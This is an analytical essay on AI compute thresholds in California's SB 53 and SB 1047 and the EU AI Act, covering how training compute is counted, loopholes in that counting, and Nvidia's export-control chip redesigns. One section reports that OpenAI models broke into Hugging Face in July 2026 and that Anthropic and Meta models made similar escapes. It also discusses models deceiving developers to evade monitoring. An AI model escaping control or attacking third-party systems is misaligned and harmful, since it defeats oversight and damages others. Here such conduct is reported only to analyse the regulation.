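McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. Regulators should therefore look at what models can do and how far AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs.

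Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because it believes it trains more efficiently, and that the company considers this reasonable. He acknowledged that publishing the information was a competitive disadvantage.

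Neither executive gave a figure for any particular model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had previously guessed that the company's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and now thinks several of them were below 10^26. An informed outsider's estimate for those models was therefore probably too high by a factor of three or more. An error that large would erase the cluster in the example above.

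Under California's definition, then, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not frontier models, although some were among the most capable in the world.

Efficiency explains this well. Kaplan and McCandlish attribute much of the recent progress to algorithms, and a model that takes less compute to train is often smaller and cheaper to run for customers. Cost was hardly the obstacle. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost of a 10^26 run at $70 million, less than 1% of that quarter's spending.

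The disclosure also does not look like bunching. A company that cut a run to escape SB 53 would give up as little compute as possible and stop at perhaps 0.99 × 10^26. It would have no legal reason to go down to 0.5 or 0.3 × 10^26, which would produce a weaker model with the same exemption. The models that used "considerably less" are therefore unlikely to be cases of avoidance. The statement is much weaker evidence about the others, because a model at 0.95 × 10^26 would also have used less than 10^26.

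Anthropic had little to gain from staying below the American threshold of 10^26. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25, the European level, to cover more Claude models, which implies that some lie between the two. If Anthropic sells those models in the EU, it already has to evaluate them and report serious incidents. If its largest models exceed 10^26, the company is also a frontier developer in California, even if its other models fall below that threshold.

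Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is weaker evidence for the same conclusion because Anthropic, like OpenAI, gave up little by asking. Its claim that it trains more efficiently than its competitors is good publicity, and McCandlish conceded that the company cannot see its competitors' training data. Outsiders cannot rule out that Anthropic considered the threshold when it planned one or two of its models. They also cannot tell whether its compute count would match a regulator's, because a regulator might include computation that Anthropic left out, such as generating training data.

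I would put far more weight on efficiency than on avoidance here.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53

According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved highly capable models, fell outside the rules because they relied solely on a threshold of 10^26 operations. But SB 53 also defines which harms a developer must report, and that definition alone may have excluded the break-in.

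Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI's two models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that none of these events triggered California's law, SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the break-in did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". That phrase could refer to the compute line or to the seriousness of the harm.

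SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the statute recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

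A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A break-in that injures nobody and does less damage than that does not meet the first three tests, however much compute went into the models. The fourth is more arguable because the models did escape OpenAI's controls. But the state would have had to find that they deceived the company and that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It would also have had to decide whether OpenAI's test was designed to provoke what happened.

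If both of OpenAI's models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, they were not frontier models, and the break-in could not have been a critical safety incident even if people had died. The legislature chose this limit deliberately. An earlier version of the bill would have covered some foundation models below the threshold, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists their exclusion among several changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

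McCandlish's statement is the only direct evidence that the compute line was decisive. He works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and says it does not know how other companies train their models. He would know how much compute was used to train the Anthropic models that escaped in similar incidents, but that does not show whether the line was decisive for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's own proposal suggests that it saw the problem in the definition of an incident. Constantin reports that the company asked California to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The request also covered models still in training. The existing law already partly covers unreleased models, since LegiScan's *Bill Text* includes a confidential channel for large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from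 internal use. But those summaries concern risks a developer foresees, not events that have already happened, such as the break-in.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, along with a test of training cost, so it would not have covered a model below the line either. But it defined incidents more broadly, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, that broader definition would be the reason.

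In November the state published a report on strengthening the law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. The recommendations fit either explanation, because wider reporting would address the narrow definition of harm and standards for all companies would address the compute threshold.

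The definition of harm was probably enough to exclude the break-in, so moving the compute line to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would probably not have made it reportable unless the legislature had also changed what counts as an incident. The existing line may also have excluded it, depending on how OpenAI trained the two models, which the company has not made public.

### Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips

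A much clearer case of a company designing around a compute-related limit involves chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. The performance threshold was 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processed. Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scored 4,992. It could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second threshold.

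Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It had the processing performance of the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule did not cover it. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the chip met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed it. The company later cut the connection speed of its newer H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the H800.

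Nvidia could choose which of two limits to stay under, and it reduced the feature that mattered less to its customers. A slower connection between chips makes it harder to use thousands of them together on one training run, but it does not slow each chip's own calculations. A developer makes a similar choice when it looks for computation that a rule does not count.

This sort of design is easier to see in chips than in training runs. Manufacturers publish exact chip specifications, so nobody has to estimate them. Nvidia also sold the A100 and the A800 at the same time in different markets, so the A100 shows what the restricted A800 would have been without the rule. Two chips whose connection speeds had differed by half ended up with the same speed. AI developers usually sell the same model everywhere, and any larger run they might have done exists only in their plans, if anywhere.

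Nvidia also had a stronger incentive to stay below the chip limit than AI developers have to stay below 10^26 operations, because crossing the chip limit meant losing sales in a large market, whereas crossing 10^26 operations mostly brings paperwork and testing. Even so, a bunching test limited to chips just below 600 gigabytes per second would have missed both of Nvidia's chips, whose speeds were a third lower than that.

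In October 2023 the US government dropped connection speed from its test and relied on processing performance and performance relative to the chip's size. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

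## Deciding which computation counts

If the rule leaves out some operations, a developer can lower its compute figure without training any less. None of the four laws settles, for example, how to treat an abandoned training run or arithmetic that chips repeat to save memory. Whether a developer near the threshold exceeds it may depend on how the developer answers such questions.

### Three standards for counting

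The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* is the narrowest of three published standards. It mostly counts operations whose results end up in the finished model. The Forum is an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a broader rule, under which providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from exceptions listed in the annex. The Commission's download page still offered only this version in late August 2026.

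*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest count, which includes all the computation that led to the model. Anything left out could become a loophole. If a rule counts the final run but ignores the search for the best way to do it, a developer can use more computation on the search and less on the run. The paper would exempt work done only to reduce risk, along with openly available resources, which a later section covers. Nobody can measure all the computation exactly, so it would allow reasonable estimates, but developers would have to itemise them so that a regulator could reject one entry without redoing the whole count.

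Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) give more of the technical reasoning in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Heim also co-wrote the 2024 paper that recommended counting only pretraining. The 2025 study acknowledges that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before developers began spending heavily on later stages.

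### Abandoned runs and research experiments

Developers often copy a partly trained model, train the copies in different ways and keep the best one. The Frontier Model Forum does not count the compute used to train the discarded copies, because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare such experiments to earlier published research, which also helps a developer without appearing in its compute count. The Commission does not specifically mention discarded copies, but it excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. This exclusion presumably covers most of them.

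The Commission is stricter about discarded data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The same reasoning seems to apply to a developer that trains five branches and releases the best. However, engineers may also use what they learn from a failed branch on later models, which is a reason to count only part of that branch's compute toward the released model, but a weak reason to count none of it.

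The phrase "learnt by humans" will also become harder to apply. If software compares the branches and picks the best one, or an AI system runs the experiments and adopts the results, humans may not learn anything. On a literal reading, that compute would count.

The Commission counts the compute used to produce any parameters that a provider merges into its model or uses as a starting point, including parameters from an otherwise discarded branch. So if a run fails and the provider resumes from a saved copy, the compute used up to that save counts, but the compute used between that save and the failure probably does not.

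Small research experiments raise the same issue as branches, but they are harder to assign to a model. Suppose a developer uses 1 × 10^24 FLOP to find a better mix of data, which lets it shorten the final run by 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its total compute falls by 1 × 10^24 FLOP, but under a rule that ignores experiments, its counted compute falls by 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would remove this advantage by counting the experiments. However, this would raise every developer's total without making any model more capable, so the law would cover more models unless the legislature also raised the threshold.

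A compromise would be to count branches that train a full-size copy of the model and exclude smaller experiments. An auditor can check a copy's size from technical records without proving what the developer meant to do with it.

### Repeated arithmetic, zeros and low precision

Training produces intermediate results that later calculations use, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Repeating all the forward calculations would add about two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six, raising a pretraining total of 7.2 × 10^24 operations to 9.6 × 10^24. The Forum and the Commission both exclude this recomputation from the count. This is sensible because recomputation saves memory without improving the model, and counting it would penalise developers whose chips have less memory.

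It is less clear whether multiplications by zero should count. In some models, two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, and certain Nvidia chips can skip those. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on the other parameters, which roughly halves the total. Neither the Forum nor the Commission gives a rule for this. Excluding multiplications by zero makes sense because they contribute nothing to the result, but counting them is simpler and does not depend on whether a particular chip skips them. A developer that excludes them should at least have to show that the parameters were zero during training, since many developers remove parameters only afterwards, to make the finished model cheaper to run.

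Hardware-based estimates can instead be too high. Nvidia's advertised peak speed for such patterns is twice its ordinary peak speed, so a developer that used the higher figure for an ordinary model would double its estimate. The Commission's example uses the ordinary speed.

Chips can also work with shorter, less precise numbers, and halving the length of each number typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The Forum and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this with evidence that, for the same number of operations, training with 32-bit numbers gives only slightly better models than 16-bit numbers. If a law weighted operations by length, as the 2022 chip export rule did, a developer could halve its compute total by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, with little loss in model quality.

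The EU Act measures only floating-point operations, and the Commission's instruction to count all operations equally refers to floating-point precision. California's definition, by contrast, covers "integer or floating-point operations", and the Forum counts integer operations like any others. A provider that did much of its training with integers (whole numbers) could therefore argue that the EU Act does not count those operations. The Commission could respond that it can designate a model below the threshold, but adding a few words to the Act would be simpler.

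Adjusting the count for operations that use less energy could remove most of a model's counted compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, the six in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D might fall to 0.16. With that factor, a pretraining run of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP would be counted as about 1.9 × 10^23, or 2% of the European threshold. But they derived the 0.16 from the energy each operation uses. An operation that uses a fortieth of the energy is still one operation, and in their annex they recommend counting all precisions equally.

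### Reinforcement learning and generated data

Rollouts are the attempts at a task that a model produces during reinforcement learning. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every attempt, producing the rollouts takes about a quarter of the compute. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, producing them takes about 77%.

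A rule that counted only parameter updates could therefore miss most of the compute in a reinforcement-learning run. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting the updates alone would miss more than 99% of the compute. They would count these rollouts because the moves depended on the program's abilities at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

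The Commission's rules lead to the same result. Rollouts contribute to the model's capabilities, and the annex counts the computation that generates private training data, including data the provider discards. The annex excludes the training of a reward model, a separate model that scores rollouts. It does not specify whether running the reward model counts, but the general rule suggests it does. The Forum's brief does not mention reinforcement learning.

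This omission mattered less when legislators drafted the EU Act, because pretraining then took 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its compute after pretraining.

The experts disagree more about synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it if other developers could reuse the data. They argue that a company that buys a dataset does not count the work that went into it, and that an auditor often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote the text. They concede that the Act's recitals favor counting this compute, and the Commission does count it unless the data is publicly accessible. The Commission's approach is harder to audit but closes a larger loophole, because without it a developer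 could use enormous amounts of compute to write, check and rewrite its training data, and report only the final run.

### Safety work

Testing a model for dangerous abilities uses compute but does not make the model more capable. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, from the count. This seems reasonable as long as the developer does not train on the results.

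Casper and colleagues would also exempt training done only to reduce risk from the count. Otherwise, a developer just below the threshold might skip safety training to avoid crossing it. Erben and colleagues warn against such exemptions because safety training often makes a model more capable too. For instance, teaching a model to follow instructions helps it refuse dangerous requests but also makes it more useful to customers.

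Judging by the only figures in their study, counting safety training would rarely discourage it. The figures are for the preference training of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Preference training teaches a model which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use it to improve both safety and general quality. It took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model, so a developer could hardly stay below a threshold by leaving it out.

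An exemption would matter much more if a developer could describe a large reinforcement-learning run as safety work. Casper and colleagues use the word "only" to prevent this, but a regulator would still have to judge the purpose of each run. A drafter could cap the exemption at, say, 1% of total computation, which would leave plenty of room for training on the scale of Tülu's. There would be a stronger case for a larger exemption if safety training needed much more computation than it does now.

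The Forum treats a separately trained safety filter as a different model, so the filter's compute does not count toward the main model's total. This exclusion is easier to verify because the filter has its own parameters.

### The standards side by side

The three standards agree on most questions of arithmetic that they address and differ mainly over which activities to count.

| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
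|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches | Excluded | Excluded if only people learn from them | Counted |
| Research experiments | No separate rule | Excluded if only people learn from them | Counted |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | No rule | Counted under the general rule | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | No rule | Counted, including discarded samples | Counted |
| Safety tests | No rule | Excluded | Exempt |
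| Safety training | No rule | Counted | Exempt if it only reduces risk |
| Precision required | Simplifications may change the total by less than 5% | Within 30%, in the provider's best judgement | Reasonable estimates |
| What to report | The best version of each model in a fixed period | The total and the method, once the model meets or will meet the threshold | An itemised account |

The state laws have no equivalent of the Commission's annex, so an American developer has to interpret a short definition for itself. The Forum's brief is an obvious place to look for help. Legislators who leave the details open may therefore end up with rules that the regulated companies wrote.

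### One project, several totals

Consider a developer that used the following amounts on one model:

- pretraining: 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- reinforcement learning, including rollouts: 1.5 × 10^24
- generating private synthetic data: 1.0 × 10^24
- discarded full-size branches: 1.0 × 10^24

None of this was safety work, and the developer used no other company's models.

| Way of counting | Total | Above 10^25? |
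|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, the narrowest reading of the Forum's brief | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, as Erben and colleagues recommend if the data are reusable | 8.7 × 10^24 | No |
| The same plus synthetic data, as the Commission requires | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Everything, as Casper and colleagues propose | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |

The narrowest reading is strained, since reinforcement learning plainly trains the model, but the brief does not rule it out. The state definitions do not mention data generation, so the total under them would probably be 8.7 × 10^24. That is less than a tenth of the American threshold, and no choice in the table would bring this developer near it.

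In Europe, the result depends on whether the discarded branches are included. Without them, the Commission's count is only 0.3 × 10^24 below the threshold, and they add more than three times that. If the branches' parameters went into the final model, or if software rather than people drew the lessons from the branches, the developer should have notified the Commission.

A developer that wants to avoid the duties needs only one exclusion to be accepted. If its full count is 1.07 × 10^25, it can get below the threshold by leaving out any one of the reinforcement learning, the synthetic data or the branches. A rule with several doubtful exclusions is therefore much weaker than a rule with one, even if each exclusion is small.

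The permitted errors are also large compared with the disputed items. The Commission's 30% margin on a report of 9.7 × 10^24 is about 2.9 × 10^24, more than the reinforcement learning and synthetic data combined. Even the Forum's 5% margin is about 0.5 × 10^24, enough to take the total over the threshold. Better definitions would still help, because honest measurement errors should sometimes raise the total and sometimes lower it, whereas a developer that chooses what to exclude can make every choice lower it.

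### Objections to broad counting

Tracking every experiment and data-generation job takes work. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found some years ago that many large companies already had internal systems for logging compute by project, and that the main cloud providers gave customers tools to track their use. CSET found no common standard like the accounting rules that let investors compare companies' finances. Broad counting would be harder for a small developer with poor records, which is a good reason to allow estimates.

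Erben and colleagues would reduce the work further by letting developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. This is too generous near a threshold. A developer that reported 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP and left out just under 20% of the total could have used more than 10^25. In the project above, reinforcement learning is about 17% of the compute that Erben and colleagues would count, so the developer might be able to omit it. A safer rule would let developers estimate small items roughly but require them to include the estimates in the total.

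Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an itemised account would show rivals how much computation a company uses for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, and how heavily it relies on synthetic data. The Commission's notices ask only for the total, to two significant figures, and a description of the method. A regulator could collect the itemised account in confidence and publish only whether the model is above the threshold. The account could still leak, but a regulator that sees only a total cannot tell what the developer excluded.

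The hardest objection concerns research used in several models. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments and uses the results in four models. Adding the full amount to each model's total would count the same work four times. Dividing it equally would add only 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP to each, and the company could reduce that share by releasing a few more small models. Dividing it in proportion to each model's own training compute would make this less effective, but the company would still have to decide which models had benefited.

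Casper and colleagues' upstream principle is therefore more convincing for branches of a single model than for general research. A regulator could require developers to report the computation used for research separately, without adding it to the total. It would then see whether a company was moving work from training runs into experiments, and in Europe it could consider this when deciding whether to look more closely at a model below the threshold.

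### How an auditor recognises a favourable reading

An auditor can start with all the chip time the developer devoted to the project. Erben and colleagues point out that a hardware-based estimate usually captures every operation, however the developer classifies it, so it gives an approximate upper bound. The developer should be able to itemize the difference between this bound and its reported total. Recomputation and evaluations will account for some of the difference, but the auditor should ask about any large remainder under a heading such as "research".

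The auditor should then reverse each doubtful exclusion in turn and check whether the total crosses the threshold. In the project above, an auditor should spend little time on an unclear item of 0.1 × 10^24 and a great deal on the branches. If the developer has resolved every doubtful question in the way that lowers its total, that pattern is stronger evidence of avoidance than any single choice.

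Timing and consistency also help, as they do in recognising an honest error. It is suspicious if the developer counted synthetic data for a model far below the threshold but excluded it for one close to the threshold, or published a dataset shortly before calculating the total. The auditor should also trace the final model's parameters back through the saved copies, because the parameters may derive from a branch that the developer listed as discarded.

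European auditors need to check which definition of training compute a provider used, because the Commission's annex has two. For ordinary general-purpose models, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider must use the broader cumulative count. A provider could take the narrower figure from its technical documentation, find that it is below 10^25 and wrongly conclude that it need not notify anyone. In the example, that figure would omit the compute used for the synthetic data and probably for the rollouts. The narrower figures would also distort a bunching test that relied on documentation from models below the threshold, unless the Commission asked their providers for cumulative figures.

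The Commission may resolve many of these questions informally. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when discussions prove insufficient. These discussions give a provider a chance to ask about a doubtful exclusion before it files its compute figure. If the AI Office accepts the exclusion, it should publish the interpretation without naming the company, so that other providers can count the same kind of computation the same way.

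## Adding up training done in stages or with other models

The project in the previous section trained one model from scratch, but developers often start from existing models. They might resume training a model they released a year ago, enlarge a smaller one, or train a new model on an older one's answers. If a rule counts each training job separately, each can stay below the threshold even though the finished model benefits from all of them.

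A model's compute total should include earlier computation if the model inherited something that computation produced. A model can inherit parameters, which leave a clear technical record, or it can learn from another model's outputs, which are harder to trace. Current rules mostly count the training that produced inherited parameters, but not the training of a model that only supplied outputs.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get a more capable model without a matching rise in the compute counted toward a threshold: heavy fine-tuning, reuse of other models (including distillation), enlarging a trained model, and using more compute when the model runs. Part of its legal analysis concerns Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, but later work, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026),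 still relies on its list of methods.

### Heavy fine-tuning

Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ mainly in the amount and type of data. A developer could therefore train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, continue on general text with another 4 × 10^25, and call the second part fine-tuning. Under a rule that counts only the first run, the model would fall below a threshold of 10^26, although its total is 1.2 × 10^26.

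The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and no regulator could track every modified model. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either at once or over several rounds added together.

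The paper's illustration of the rule mistakenly treats models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations as reaching the American threshold of 10^26. Adding 15% for fine-tuning brings the total to only about 1.7 × 10^25. The original run would have to use about 8.7 × 10^25 operations for that 15% to bring the total to the threshold.

### Where the 15% comes from

The 15% is meant to be the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model. It rests on a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually known by the name of its main model, Chinchilla. From that study's data, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model's loss varies by about 1% through chance, so a fall of about 2% would show with 95% confidence that the training had helped. They then calculate how much compute brings the loss down to 98% of its original value:

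0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is a 14.4% increase, which they round up to 15%. The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent of 0.15 does not apply to the whole loss. The published Chinchilla formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible part. If the developer divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way, the other two terms together fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15 (more exactly −0.154, which is 0.34 × 0.28 divided by 0.34 + 0.28).

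Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Lowering the total loss by 2% means removing about 0.039, or 16% of the reducible part, which takes about three times the compute. This multiple grows with the size of the original run, because larger runs have less reducible loss left.

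| Original training compute | Total compute needed for a 2% fall in loss | Fall in loss from 15% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | About 3 times the original | 0.3% |
| 10^25 | About 6 times | 0.2% |
| 10^26 | About 14 times | 0.1% |

Fine-tuning is at a further disadvantage because it does not add parameters. If only the data can grow, a model trained optimally with 10^26 operations would need about 27 times its original compute. So 15% more training lowers the loss by much less than the 1% the paper treats as noise.

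Even with the number corrected, almost no later training would count under the rule. By the paper's method, fine-tuning a model like Chinchilla would count only once it used twice as much compute as the original run, and fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations would count only once it used 13 times as much.

A drafter could still choose 15% for administrative convenience, but the convenience gained would be small. Adding 1% to a total matters only for a model already within 1% of the threshold, so counting small amounts of fine-tuning brings in very few extra models. Excluding them creates a second cutoff that developers can stay under. A developer with an original run of 9 × 10^25 could add 1.3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning, reach a true total of 1.03 × 10^26, and still report 9 × 10^25.

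### What reinforcement learning changed

The method also measures the wrong thing, because developers fine-tune models to perform particular tasks, not to lower their loss on general text. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves chart three families of models that improved on tests after fine-tuning that used less than 10% of the original compute. They also cite a technique that greatly improved results using only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. They treat such cases as exceptions, because studies at the time found that fine-tuning rarely gave a model new general abilities.

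Reasoning models have made that assumption hard to defend. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built from GPT-4o using less than 10% more compute. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, but the added training taught it to use the extra time. Under a 15% rule, none of that added training would have counted.

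Unlike o1's training, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero would have exceeded the rule's cutoff, because it used about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining of its base model. This training raised the model's score on an American mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. But the two results don't suggest that o1's training mattered less.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast has to slow once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's budget. But at that rate, later training for many of the largest models would soon have exceeded a 15% exclusion, making the exclusion irrelevant to them.

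Counting every operation equally still understates the effect of training that brings large gains for little compute. A rule could give reinforcement learning extra weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be, and it would differ between tasks. Even a full count is an imperfect measure of ability, as shown by the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### How the laws treat later training

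Legislators have mostly rejected a minimum for training by the same developer. They use one mainly to decide when a modified model becomes a new model that somebody has to take responsibility for.

| Rule | When later training counts |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, same provider | Always |
| EU guidelines, modification by another company | As a guide, when it exceeds a third of the original compute |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | When it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costs over $10 million, and starts from a model already covered |
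| California SB 53 | Always, if it is fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or another material modification |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal | When it exceeds 15% of the original compute |

Recital 111 of the EU Act describes cumulative compute as including activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". A provider could argue from those words that training after release does not count. The European Commission rejects that reading in its guidelines, which treat everything the provider does after the large pretraining run starts, before or after release, as development of the same model. Renaming an update therefore does not restart the count. But the guidelines are not binding, so removing the ambiguity from the recital would be safer.

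SB 53 closed a gap in SB 1047, which was vetoed. Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047 as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then another 4 × 10^25 would apparently have fallen outside the bill, unless a court treated the second stage as part of the original training. SB 53 adds the two stages together, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

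The Commission's one-third rule applies when a different company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model in this way takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

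The European Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. SB 1047 would have used a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations, which is a smaller share of a larger original run. It is 30% of a run of 10^26, close to the Commission's third, but only 6% of a run of 5 × 10^26, for which a third would be about 1.7 × 10^26.

The one-third rule leaves a small gap just below the European threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so the second company would not normally become a provider and has no total to report. The gap affects original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the largest total that can go unreported is about 1.3 × 10^25. A drafter could close the gap by also making the modifier a provider whenever its work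 takes the combined total over the threshold.

Reinforcement learning could widen the gap. When the original model is below the threshold, the guidelines apply the narrower of their two definitions of training compute to the modification. A modifier might therefore leave rollouts out of its count, though they can take up most of the compute it uses.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third cutoff and says that its approach may change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) refers to guidelines on general-purpose AI issued in April and July 2026, so a company close to the cutoff should check for changes to the July 2025 text. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different test, based on changes in the model's behaviour. This test suits reinforcement learning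 better, but modifiers can apply it only once they have a modified model to test.

### Enlarging and merging models

In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger model, adds new ones and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance by between 20% and 76%.

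Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, such as BERT and GPT-2. The 76% saving was on DeiT-B, an image model, and the same method saved 60% on a small GPT model and 39% on BERT. The evidence does not show how much a developer would save near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

A cumulative count solves only one of the two problems that expansion raises. If a developer trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enlarges it and trains the result with another 6 × 10^24, each stage is below the European threshold but the total, 1.2 × 10^25, is above it. The European Commission counts the compute behind inherited parameters, so this model exceeds the threshold. Expansion is probably also a "material modification" under the American definitions.

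If the two stages use only 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, the total is 8 × 10^24, although the model may match one trained from scratch with twice as much. No law counts the compute a developer saved. The paper proposes lowering the threshold for expanded models to half its usual level, or to about a fifth if the regulator wants to allow for the largest savings. That would treat expansion more harshly than a better architecture or cleaner data, which can save just as much. It would also give developers a reason to waste compute by training from scratch. Periodically lowering the threshold for all models would treat different efficiency gains more evenly.

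Merging models creates the opposite problem. Developers sometimes average the parameters of separately trained models, and the Commission counts the compute used to train each one. Erben and colleagues point out that the merged model's abilities do not rise in proportion to the total compute. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train could therefore trigger the European duties with little increase in danger. The provider can contest the classification. This seems better than exempting merges, because an exemption would let a developer avoid the duties by training a model in pieces and combining them. If the merged models share an earlier stage of training, the provider should count that stage only once.

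### Distillation and other kinds of reuse

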